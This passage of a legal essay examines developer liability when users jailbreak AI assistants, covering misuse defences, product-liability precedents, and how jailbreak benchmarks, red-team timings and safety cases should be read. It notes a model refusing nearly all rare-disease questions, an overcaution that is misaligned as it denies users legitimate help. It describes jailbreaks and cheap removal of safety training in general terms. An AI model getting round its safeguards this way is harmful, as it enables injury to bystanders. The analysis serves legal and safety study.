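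A safe harbour protects developers that meet specified standards from some or all liability. Texas has a limited one in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. A company accused of breaking that law can defend itself by showing that it found the violation through red-teaming, or that it substantially followed a recognized risk-management framework such as NIST's. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, so a developer cannot use this defence against an injured person's design claim.

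Other proposals would have affected private lawsuits. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let developers obtain certification from state-approved private bodies and use it as a defence in injury cases. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress the same year, would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor, uses its AI and a client is harmed, provided the developer publishes certain technical information. It would not cover the running example, because the user there is a member of the public with an ordinary account.

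The argument for a safe harbour starts from uncertainty about liability, because different juries may reach opposite conclusions about the same filter. Each jury will also know about a successful jailbreak that the developer may never have seen. Fear of being judged in hindsight could push developers towards over-refusal. With a clear standard, a small company would know what to build. The standard could also reward developers for publishing test results that they might otherwise hide from claimants' lawyers.

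The main argument against a safe harbour is that attackers can find new jailbreaks before the standard changes. A filter that passes certification in March may fail against a jailbreak that spreads in April, and a developer with guaranteed immunity would have less reason to respond. Large developers would probably have the most influence over the standard, which raises again Goldman's concern about Walters and Hand's concern about industries that set their own tests. A safe harbour would also leave the injured bystander to bear the loss, since the user who caused it may be in prison or have no money.

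A rebuttable presumption would be a better compromise than immunity. Indiana and Colorado already have such presumptions for products that meet the state of the art. For a model, the presumption could cover only the subjects on which independent testers had recently tried to defeat the safeguards, and it could lapse after a major update. A claimant could rebut it with evidence that the developer knew of a working jailbreak and failed to respond within a reasonable time. Developers would then have a reason to test their safeguards and keep repairing them.

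## When the user defeats the safeguard

Even if the injured person proves that a better filter was available at a reasonable cost, the developer in the running example can reply that its assistant refused and that the user got dangerous help only by working around the refusal. Courts have long hesitated to make a manufacturer pay when somebody deliberately defeats a safety device, although they don't always rule for the manufacturer.

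### How misuse enters a design claim

According to the official comments to the 1998 Restatement, misuse can bear on whether the product was defective, what caused the injury, and how to divide responsibility for it.

A maker has to design only for uses it should have foreseen, so a product isn't defective for failing to withstand misuse that nobody could have expected. A court may also accept that the product was defective but find the misuse so extraordinary that it breaks the chain of causation. Either argument defeats the claim entirely. If both the design and the misuse contributed to the injury, jurors in most states assign each a percentage of the fault.

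Shared fault works differently when the victim is a bystander. A user who sues over their own injury can lose part of the award for their own misconduct. The victim in the running example did nothing wrong, so the award isn't reduced, but the developer may still try to assign most of the fault to the user. In California, a defendant that is only partly at fault can owe all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If the user is in prison and has no money, the developer may have to cover all of the economic losses, and the victim may be unable to collect the user's share of the pain and suffering damages.

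States also disagree about who bears the burden of proof on misuse. Under California's standard jury instruction, the maker must prove that the misuse was so "highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. In New Jersey, the injured person must prove that any misuse was foreseeable.

### Whether developers should expect jailbreaks

A developer would have trouble arguing that jailbreaks are unforeseeable, because it hires people to attempt them, publishes the results and forbids jailbreaking in its terms of use.

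Courts have found misuse foreseeable on weaker evidence. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes Rogers v. Ingersoll-Rand (1997), in which a road-milling machine reversed over a worker in one of its blind spots. Ingersoll-Rand blamed the machine's owner for poor maintenance and improper operation. The court held that jurors could expect the company to anticipate human error around large machines and guard against it. It upheld awards of $10.2 million in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages. A manager had called testing extra safety features a "complete waste of time", which probably hurt the company's case.

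The driver of the milling machine made a mistake, whereas a jailbreak is deliberate. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of misuse was foreseeable, and by now jailbreaking clearly is. The developer can say that it expected people to try jailbreaks but could not have predicted this particular one. That argument would also excuse carmakers, who can't predict any particular crash either.

Foreseeability depends on what a developer should have foreseen, and jailbreaks are so well known that a company could not plead ignorance by cancelling its tests. Developers might still object that they are punished for testing when their own reports become evidence of what they foresaw. But foreseeability only requires them to take reasonable precautions, and a good safeguard can satisfy that duty even if someone eventually defeats it.

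### OpenAI's answer in Raine

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit on November 25, 2025. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*, quotes the main passage, which says that, to the extent anything "caused" the death, the harm was due "in whole or in part" to Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The wording leaves room for every version of the defence. "Unforeseeable" concerns the limits of OpenAI's duty, "in whole" suggests a break in causation, and "in part" suggests shared fault. Lawyers routinely plead every available defence at this stage because they may lose any they omit, so the passage does not reveal which argument OpenAI will rely on at trial.

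Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that OpenAI accused Raine of using ChatGPT without parental permission, using it for purposes related to suicide and self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI's terms said that users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

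OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

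The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family filed before OpenAI's answer, partly supports this. It alleges that ChatGPT told him which innocent explanation would let it continue, and that it helped him once he gave that explanation. If jurors believe this, it will be hard to say he broke through a barrier. The family also says that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange, so he sometimes had no safeguard to bypass.

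The parental permission rule also looks weak, because the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16, and that OpenAI neither verified ages nor stopped minors from opening accounts without consent. A company that had a user's age on file and kept serving him can't easily argue that his age made the use unforeseeable. The evidence about his earlier suicidal thoughts could damage the family's case more, because it concerns what caused his death and doesn't depend on the terms of use.

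No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence in Raine or any other chatbot case. Coordinating the California cases delayed the first opportunity for a ruling. The April 2026 ruling in the Soelberg estate's federal case dealt only with that case's overlap with the family's state lawsuit, according to the Daily Journal (2026). According to Law360, OpenAI's request to dismiss the Florida State University case concerns the company's duty, not how the gunman used ChatGPT.

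More plaintiffs are relying on how easily users get past safeguards. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and point out that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent. A user's ability to defeat a safeguard directly supports that kind of accusation, because it suggests that the company's assurances were false.

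### What a ban in the terms of use can do

A bystander never agreed to the assistant's terms, so the terms can't waive the bystander's rights. They may not offer much protection against a user's claims either. Under Section 18 of the Restatement, as FindLaw summarizes it, contractual disclaimers do not bar or reduce valid product liability claims. Minors can also generally cancel their contracts.

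The terms can still serve as evidence that the user knew the conduct was forbidden, which may increase the user's share of the fault. They also work as a kind of instruction, and makers are usually entitled to expect people to follow instructions. But under the Restatement's comments, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. Similarly, a factory can't leave the guard off a saw and rely on a sign forbidding employees to touch the blade.

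A ban on jailbreaking helps the developer more if the developer enforces it. Suspending users who repeatedly try to defeat the safeguards shows that the developer treated the ban as part of its protection. If it enforced the ban only after being sued, jurors may reasonably suspect that its lawyers wrote the ban for use in lawsuits.

### Removed guards

The best precedent for developers is probably Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980). Reed-Prentice sold a plastics company a molding machine with a safety gate across its moving parts. The company wanted to mold beads directly onto a nylon cord, which it could not do with the gate intact, so it cut a hole in the gate. A 17-year-old operator's hand went through the hole and was caught in the machine. There was evidence that Reed-Prentice knew or should have known that the gate prevented this kind of work.

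New York's highest court rejected the claim anyway. It held that a manufacturer is not liable when a substantial modification after the sale causes the injury, and that foreseeability does not matter when someone consciously bypasses a built-in safety feature. A manufacturer does not have to design a product that is "impossible to abuse". The court recognized that workers' compensation law might prevent the operator from suing his employer, but refused to treat the manufacturer as an insurer for that reason. A developer could likewise argue that it should not have to compensate a bystander just because the attacker has no money.

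Robinson fits a hosted model poorly in one respect. The plastics company physically changed a machine that had left the maker's control. A user who types a clever request changes nothing, because the assistant is meant to accept requests, and the model stays on the developer's computers. The Raine family pleads that GPT-4o reached their son without any change in its condition. A New York court could still apply Robinson's language about bypassing safety features to a jailbreak. The better reading is that the Robinson court was protecting manufacturers from what customers do in their own factories, which manufacturers can neither see nor stop.

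Other states give manufacturers less protection. In Soler v. Castmaster (1984), an employer altered a die-casting machine so that it ran automatically, and the machine injured a worker's hand. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the alteration would not defeat the claim if it was foreseeable and the original lack of a guard helped cause the injury.

New York later limited the practical effect of its rule. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), a 17-year-old grocery worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed its guard. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 without a warning against using it unguarded. In 1962, after learning that many customers were removing the guards, it began putting warnings on new machines. The court held that a maker can be liable for failing to warn even when the modification bars a design claim, partly because a warning costs much less than a redesign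 and the maker is well placed to learn how customers use its products.

A federal appeals court then upheld the verdict for Luis Liriano. The jurors had assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the employer, and a further trial had assigned a third of the overall fault to Liriano. The decision doesn't give the victim in the running example a warning claim, because no warning would have reached them. Its reasoning about knowledge is more useful, because a developer that learns of a jailbreak can update its filter for everyone, while Hobart could not go to every grocery store and put the guards back.

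### Poisoned capsules and child-resistant lighters

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. Johnson & Johnson introduced packaging with three tamper-resistant features. In 1986, Diane Elsroth died in New York after somebody defeated all three and poisoned another bottle.

Tampering was foreseeable by then, but the federal trial court in Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson (1988) still dismissed the design claim. Relying on Robinson, it held that the law required reasonable resistance to tampering, and that no package could be completely tamper-proof. The decision is a good argument against treating a foreseeable jailbreak as automatic proof of a defect. It is also easier to accept because Johnson & Johnson had responded to the earlier deaths. A company that had kept selling the old bottle would have had a much weaker defense.

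A child who starts a fire with a lighter is also misusing it, though without deciding to break a rule. In Calles v. Scripto-Tokai (2007), a three-year-old girl died in a fire that started when she or her twin sister used a utility lighter. The lighter had an on/off switch but no child-resistant mechanism. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the lighter met the expectations of ordinary adult buyers because it produced a flame as intended. But the court also held that jurors could find the design defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, and that the obvious danger of fire did not automatically protect the maker.

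A product can be child-resistant even if some children can defeat its safeguard. The federal standard for cigarette lighters requires a design to resist at least 85% of a panel of young children in a timed test. The standard specifies who is trying to defeat the safeguard and how much effort they are likely to make, and a claim about a jailbreak needs a similar specification.

### Fertilizer bombs and stolen cars

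After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the building's owner sued fertilizer manufacturers, arguing that additives would have made their products harder to turn into explosives. In Port Authority v. Arcadian (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. It concluded that the products were not dangerous in themselves and that a few bombings over several decades did not make this use objectively foreseeable. It also concluded that the terrorists' actions broke the chain of causation.

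Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing lost a similar case, Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives (1998). The appeals court reasoned that making such a bomb was so complicated that only a few people could do it, so the manufacturer had no reason to expect the crime. Farmers also would not have considered the product unreasonably dangerous for its ordinary use.

Developers can draw on these cases when a user commits a serious crime that required a lot of further work. But an assistant may do some of that work. If it explains the difficult parts to someone who could not have managed them alone, it removes the complexity that protected the manufacturer in Gaines-Tabb. The fertilizer companies also had no contact with the bombers as they built the bomb, whereas a developer can observe a user's requests as they arrive.

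The Kia and Hyundai theft litigation concerns a much easier crime. Electronic immobilizers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key, were standard on 96% of other makers' 2015 models but only 26% of Hyundai and Kia models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group. Online videos showing how to steal the unprotected cars began spreading in 2021, and many of the thieves were teenagers. By February 2023, the federal traffic safety agency knew of at least 14 crashes and eight deaths linked to the thefts.

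Car owners, insurers and cities sued. In November 2023, federal judge James Selna largely refused to dismiss the cities' claims, finding it plausible that leaving out immobilizers had foreseeably led to the thefts. The companies settled with a class of owners and began to offer a free software update. Neither the settlement nor a ruling on the pleadings establishes that the cars were defective, and most of the claims were for financial losses, not injuries.

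The thieves and the bombers both acted on purpose, so intention does not explain why the two groups of cases went differently. The thieves had a far easier task. The cars also lacked a safeguard that most competitors had installed, and once the videos spread, the companies knew that many people were exploiting its absence.

### Circumvention effort

Courts have no name for this difference, but "circumvention effort" describes it reasonably well. The term means the time, skill, money and number of attempts a person needs to defeat a safeguard. A claimant should measure this effort separately for the person who first finds a method and for those who reuse it.

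Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert spends three weeks, or 120 working hours, finding a jailbreak and then posts it online. Another 1,000 people each use it in five minutes. The average effort is then about 12 minutes per success. A developer that told jurors its safeguard takes three weeks to beat would be describing only the first of 1,001 users.

Some jailbreaks are harder to copy because they depend on the course of a particular conversation, or on luck, since the model's answers vary. Others stop working after a small update. The expert should therefore measure the effort needed to repeat a method rather than assume it is zero.

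The effort needed to find a way to defeat a safeguard is the better measure of how good the design was at release. Once the method is public, the danger is better judged by how much effort it takes to repeat. A safeguard that was reasonable in March can therefore be unreasonable in June without any change to its code.

This implies a duty to watch for jailbreaks and repair them. The law on repairs after a sale is patchy. The Restatement recognizes a duty to warn about dangers a maker discovers later, but FindLaw noted at the time that most states had not yet accepted the duty or decided the point. The Restatement imposes a duty to recall products only in limited circumstances, mainly because recalls are expensive. A hosted model has no product to recall. If the court judges the service as it stood on the day of the conversation, failure to repair it is part of the design claim.

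The developer would need a reasonable time to respond. How long depends on the danger, on how quickly people are copying the method and on how many legitimate requests an emergency fix would block. A method that gives full access to instructions for a biological weapon might justify blocking a whole subject for a few days, but one that produces insulting poems would not. That time should start when the developer knew or should have known about the method. Otherwise a company could protect itself by never reading its own reports, and Ingersoll-Rand's experience suggests that jurors dislike such indifference.

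### Four users

A user who rephrases a refused question once has spent only a few seconds and may not realize there was a safeguard to defeat, so it would be odd to call this misuse. If the assistant then gives seriously dangerous help, the victim has a strong argument that the safeguard was poor. The developer has little basis for arguing that the user misused the product, although it can still argue that the user's later crime caused the injury.

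A persistent teenager with no particular skill may spend weeks trying to defeat a safeguard, and the developer will emphasize how long it took. But the effort consists of many small, visible steps, which give the developer repeated chances to intervene. In Raine, the complaint says that OpenAI's systems flagged two or three messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. Davies (2025), in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*, reports that OpenAI has since added parental controls, including notices to parents when a child appears distressed. Courts generally compare a child's conduct with that of other children of the same age, which would also limit the teenager's share of the fault. But a 16-year-old is expected to show more judgment than a small child, and jurors could assign substantial blame to one who used the help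 to hurt somebody else.

The developer's defense is strongest when the attacker is skilled. Elsroth suggests that the victim's claim should fail if the attacker spent three weeks finding a method nobody had seen before and the developer had installed the safeguards a careful company would use. To succeed, the victim would need to show something more, perhaps that the developer's own testers had reported the same weakness, or that its monitoring had flagged the account hundreds of times and nobody had looked.

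Someone who copies a published method may be just as malicious as the skilled attacker, and knows just as well that the rules forbid it. Jurors could easily confuse the user's blame, which depends on intent, with the quality of the safeguard, which depends on how easily it fails. If the user copied the method an hour after somebody posted it, the developer can fairly say that it had no time to react. If the method had been circulating for three months, the developer is in a much weaker position, and the case looks more like the stolen cars.

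### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case because the developer gives up most of the advantages that make it reasonable to hold a hosted service responsible. The developer can't see requests, suspend users or update copies that people have already downloaded.

Someone who tricks an unaltered open-weight model has not modified it, so the argument is much the same as for a hosted model, apart from monitoring and repair. The argument is different for retraining, in which a person with the parameters trains the model further until it stops refusing. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported undoing the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. One person can also publish the altered copy, so that others only have to download it.

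The developer's argument starts with the text of section 402A, which applies to a product that reaches the user "without substantial change" in its condition. Retraining changes the model's parameters to remove a safety feature. That is very close to cutting a hole in a machine's gate, and under Robinson it would not matter that the developer expected it. The license may also forbid such retraining. A business that retrains the model and sells the result is itself a manufacturer. Under the Restatement, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component was itself defective or the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product.

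The injured person would answer that people release open-weight models so that others can alter them. New York recognizes an exception to Robinson for products that the maker purposely designed to work without a safety feature. In Lopez v. Precision Papers (1986), the state's highest court let a claim proceed over a forklift whose overhead guard was removable. In a state that follows Soler, it may be enough that the developer could foresee the retraining. A more basic objection to the developer's argument is that if almost anyone can remove a safeguard cheaply, it is doubtful whether the product had much of a safeguard when it left the developer's hands.

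The injured person has the stronger argument on foreseeability. A developer that publishes parameters so that people can retrain them can foresee that some will do so for bad purposes. But New York courts might still apply Robinson, since a model that refuses harmful requests isn't designed to be used without refusals in quite the way that a forklift with a detachable guard is designed to be used without the guard.

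An injured person who won that argument would still have to name a safer design. An output filter would not be enough, because a user who can retrain the model can also switch off the filter. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising, since O'Brien and colleagues found that the effect of removal can survive retraining. A claimant could therefore have a good case against a developer that released a model with detailed knowledge of biological weapons when it could have screened the data cheaply. Data screening would hardly help someone who lost their savings to a fraudulent email, because a model that can write a polite business letter can also write a fraudulent one.

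The remaining alternative is to offer the model only as a hosted service. This would restore filters and monitoring but take away what many people want from an open-weight model. Hospitals can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study how it works. A court that treated hosting as the safer design would come close to deciding that nobody should release open-weight models at all. Courts have usually refused to make that kind of judgement about a whole category of product.

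That reluctance has a serious drawback for very capable models. The developer's decision to publish may be the last chance to control who uses the model and for what, and ordinary design law gives a court little basis for reviewing that decision unless a safer version of the same model was possible. A legislature could set conditions for release, such as testing how much dangerous help a model gives after someone has retrained it. Even without such a rule, a developer has good reason to run that test before publishing, since a jury may later ask why it relied on safety training that it knew other people could remove.

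## What robustness tests can establish

Developers and claimants both rely on robustness tests, for example when a developer says that an expert took three weeks to beat its safeguard, or a claimant says that a rival's filter would have withstood the attack. These tests range from trying a fixed list of forbidden requests to paying people to attack the system for months, and readers can easily conclude more from a result than the test supports.

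### Attack success rate

Most tests report an attack success rate, which is the share of test attempts in which a model gives the harmful help requested. The simplest way to measure this is to run a fixed benchmark. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 forbidden requests in ten categories. Experts for both sides can run the same list on a service with and without the proposed filter, which makes the comparison fair. But a developer can also train its model on a public list, and a good score may then show only that the model has learned to refuse those requests.

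The result of a robustness test depends heavily on the requests it uses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier study that used 160 requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies. The models in that study answered between 31% and 52% of the requests without a jailbreak, but some of the requests seem harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

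The number of attempts matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another study in which one jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests and its rival on 31%, but the researchers had given the first method 392 answers per request to choose from and the second only one. A model with a 1% chance of giving harmful help on each attempt has about a 98% chance of giving it at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also put the 160 requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and on a setting that made its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

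Two laboratories can test the same model honestly and report very different attack success rates because they try each request a different number of times. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving harmful help each time it receives any of 100 requests. A laboratory that tries each request once will report a rate of about 5%. A laboratory that tries each one 50 times, and counts a request as successful if any of the answers is harmful, will report about 92%. But if the model always gives harmful help with five of the requests and never with the other 95, both laboratories will report 5%.

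The user in the running example kept trying, so the second laboratory's method matches the user's behavior more closely. Its result would still overstate the danger if account monitoring would have stopped the user after ten attempts, when the chance of success was about 40%.

Someone also has to decide which answers count as harmful, and that grader is usually another model. If *r* is the true success rate, *s* is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and *f* is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags, then on average

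measured rate = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that each give harmful answers half the time, and a grader that correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. For the first model, the grader catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Jurors would naturally conclude that the second model was safer, although the two are equally dangerous.

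Grading mistakes distort a measured failure rate most when the model rarely fails. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, compared its automated grader with human judgements of 600 answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grader missed 23.6% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. With those error rates, a model that truly failed once in 1,000 attempts would appear to fail about 24 times. FAR.AI reduces this problem by counting only jailbreaks that work on at least three-quarters of the requests about a subject, so a few grading mistakes make little difference. An expert who reports a raw rate should at least have people reread the flagged answers.

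### The FAR.AI comparison

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models. It assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from 67 components, most adapted from public sources. Software combined the components at random for 1,000 of the candidates, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. FAR.AI tried the candidates on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Each candidate had to pass two small trials before FAR.AI ran it on all 72 requests for a subject. FAR.AI also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak, to imitate a user who repeats the question.

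| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random | Technical requests answered without a jailbreak (out of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 | 0 |

FAR.AI's comparison is close to the evidence a claimant would want against the developer of one of the weaker models. FAR.AI used the same requests and candidates on every model, and the better results came from competing products already on the market. Timm and colleagues add that developers could prevent these weaknesses with publicly described methods that other companies already use, which bears directly on whether a safer design was feasible.

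FAR.AI's comparison is limited as evidence of a better design. It did not cover fraud or ordinary violence, and it included no harmless requests, so it did not measure over-refusal. Claude Fable 5 blocked all 360 plain requests before the model began to answer, but in other researchers' tests it also refused nearly every question in a set about rare diseases.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar figures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, reports that a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24 to find, which is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also adjust for near-duplicates and for the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably, and get $206, or $954 for an attacker who skips the cheap early trial. The ranking stayed the same however the researchers set the calculation.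 All these prices cover only the text sent and received, not the cost of replacing suspended accounts.

A test that finds no universal jailbreak does not show that the model has none. FAR.AI found none in the earlier GPT-5.5 either, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found one within hours, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*. Someone has also found one in GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

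These findings are compatible because FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks and deliberately left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, whereas AISI's testers can change their approach as they learn. Defences that look strong on fixed tests often weaken under adaptive testing. A developer that passes FAR.AI's test has shown that its safeguards withstand one set of well-known attacks, while one that fails has a weakness that its competitors have already dealt with.

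### What zero failures prove

Suppose a developer's expert reports 3,000 jailbreak attempts and no successes. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. With 3,000 attempts, the expert can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.1%.

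That limit may not be very reassuring for a large service. A service might have a billion conversations a year, with a serious jailbreak attempt in one of every 10,000 (an invented figure). A success rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 100 successes in those 100,000 attempts. The true number could be zero, because the rule gives only an upper limit. To bring the limit down to one success a year, the developer would need 300,000 test attempts without a success.

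Grading errors can weaken the result further. FAR.AI's grader missed a third of the harmful answers about biology, and at that rate the limit after 3,000 clean attempts rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. The limit might be higher still for a well-defended model. FAR.AI's staff read 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no harmful ones, so they could not measure how often the grader would miss harmful answers from those models.

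Test attempts are seldom independent, either. The 3,000 attempts might consist of 30 methods, each tried on 100 requests. If each method tends to work on nearly everything or nearly nothing, the expert effectively has closer to 30 observations than 3,000, so the limit is about 10%.

The most serious difficulty is that attackers do not pick methods at random. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of FAR.AI's random candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those the experienced tester chose. An expert who had run only the random test could have calculated a correct confidence interval around 1.8% and still badly misled the jury about what a skilled person could do.

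FAR.AI's own figure of $14,000 for the two stronger models has the same weakness. Timm and colleagues derived it from the rule of three, and say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That claim is too strong, because the calculation assumes that the attacker draws candidates at random from FAR.AI's collection, and it gives a lower bound only on the average cost. A lucky attacker could spend less. If three candidates in 1,000 worked, someone drawing at random would have about a one in four chance of finding one within the first 100.

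### Paid attackers

Red-teaming and bug bounties avoid the sampling problem because participants look for whatever works. A single success proves that that version of the service had a weakness, which may be all a claimant needs to show that the developer knew about it.

A failure to find a jailbreak is harder to interpret, because it depends on who took part, how long they spent and what they stood to gain. People spent 4,720 hours attacking Anthropic's prototype filters, an average of about 26 hours each, so the test does not show what one determined expert could do in three months. A bounty can also make a service look weaker than it is if the developer does not suspend participants' accounts.

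The terms of the contest also limit what its results can show. A developer that pays only for universal jailbreaks will learn little about attacks that produce a single harmful answer. A claimant's lawyer should therefore ask for the rules and the rejected entries as well as the headline result.

### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

AISI comes closer to measuring circumvention effort. Working with leading developers, its testers record how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, they had found one in every system they had tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak for help with biological misuse, because it still had a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method.

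Differences between subjects and between developers are also large. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave further figures in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The newest figure comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

| Published | What AISI attacked | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Two systems released six months apart, for biological misuse | 10 minutes, then over 7 hours |
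| December 2025 | One model, for biological misuse and for other harms | About 5 hours and about 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Recent models from different developers | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's newest chatbot, for hacking help | About 6 hours |

Safeguards may have kept improving between the tests in the first and last rows. The May 2026 test concerned hacking, and AISI had earlier found most subjects outside biology much easier to attack, so six hours may well represent progress. Davies also says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve, so the team probably achieves more in an hour in 2026 than it did in 2024.

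Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric". It leaves out the number of attempts, which could matter most to a service that monitors accounts. In one test that The Star describes, AISI's team used software to send an AI system thousands of automated prompts before its safeguards failed. A few hours of work could therefore involve far more activity than an ordinary account could produce unnoticed. AISI expects a novice to need much longer than its experts, but its figures do not measure how long someone would need to copy a method that an expert had already published.

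The figures are still useful to claimants, because AISI says developers' effort and investment explain most of the differences. Data from a public attack competition support this. Models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A developer would therefore struggle to argue that better safeguards had to wait for a more intelligent model. However, AISI does not name the systems it compares, so a claimant cannot use the 10-minute result against a particular company without first finding out whose system was tested.

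### Incident records

Records of real incidents show how the whole service performed with its monitoring on and a real user, which most tests leave out. They can also establish when the developer learned of a weakness. For example, Amazon's researchers reported a bypass of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the dates of the report and the repair are both known. The case also shows why an expert has to match the evidence to the version of the system. Anthropic had added a classifier before FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, so the July result does not show how the model would have performed in June.

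An incident count is poor evidence of how often safeguards fail, because it depends on how hard the developer looks. A company that reviews suspicious accounts may record 50 successful jailbreaks in a year while a careless competitor records none, so jurors who saw only those totals would blame the wrong company.

Reviewers could read a random sample of conversations that the monitoring did not flag. If they read 3,000 and find no harmful help, the rule of three again gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate of harmful help. This time the sample comes from real use, but reviewers could miss things and users might object to strangers reading their conversations. That limit would still allow a million harmful conversations in a billion, so a developer would probably do better to sample from accounts with some sign of risk.

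### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that connects these results to danger to the public, which none of them measures. It begins with a specific claim, such as that the assistant will cause fewer than two additional serious injuries a year, then breaks the claim into steps and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long used safety cases for hazards such as nuclear plants.

A simple calculation of misuse risk, with invented figures, might run as follows. Each year 1,000 people seek dangerous help from the assistant, and one in ten of those who get it will injure someone they would not otherwise have injured. Without safeguards, the expected number of additional injuries is 100 a year. Tests suggest that only 2% of these people, or 20, have the skill and patience to get past the filter. Account monitoring stops half of them, so ten get help and the expected number of additional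 injuries falls to one a year.

Writing the argument down shows how much its conclusion depends on each assumption. Suppose somebody publishes a jailbreak that 40% of would-be attackers can use, and the developer takes a month to block it. The expected total for the year rises from one injury to about 2.6, so the developer's claim no longer holds. The argument should therefore cover how quickly the developer blocks jailbreaks as well as how good the filter is.

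The weakest step is usually inferring how attackers will behave from how many hours testers needed. AISI can time its own experts, but no test described here measures how many angry or greedy people give up after an hour. This is partly why Timm and colleagues set only a minimum standard. They say a full safety case requires detailed modelling of risks as well as strict testing.

A safety case written before launch could help either side in court. The developer can use it to show that it thought carefully about misuse, and the claimant can look for an assumption that the developer had reason to doubt. For example, if the safety case assumed repairs within a day and the logs show that they took six weeks, the claimant would need little expert evidence to explain the problem.

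### Expert evidence under Rule 702

For most other evidence of this kind, the claimant will need an expert. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party that calls a qualified expert to show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- reliable principles and methods produced it
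- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

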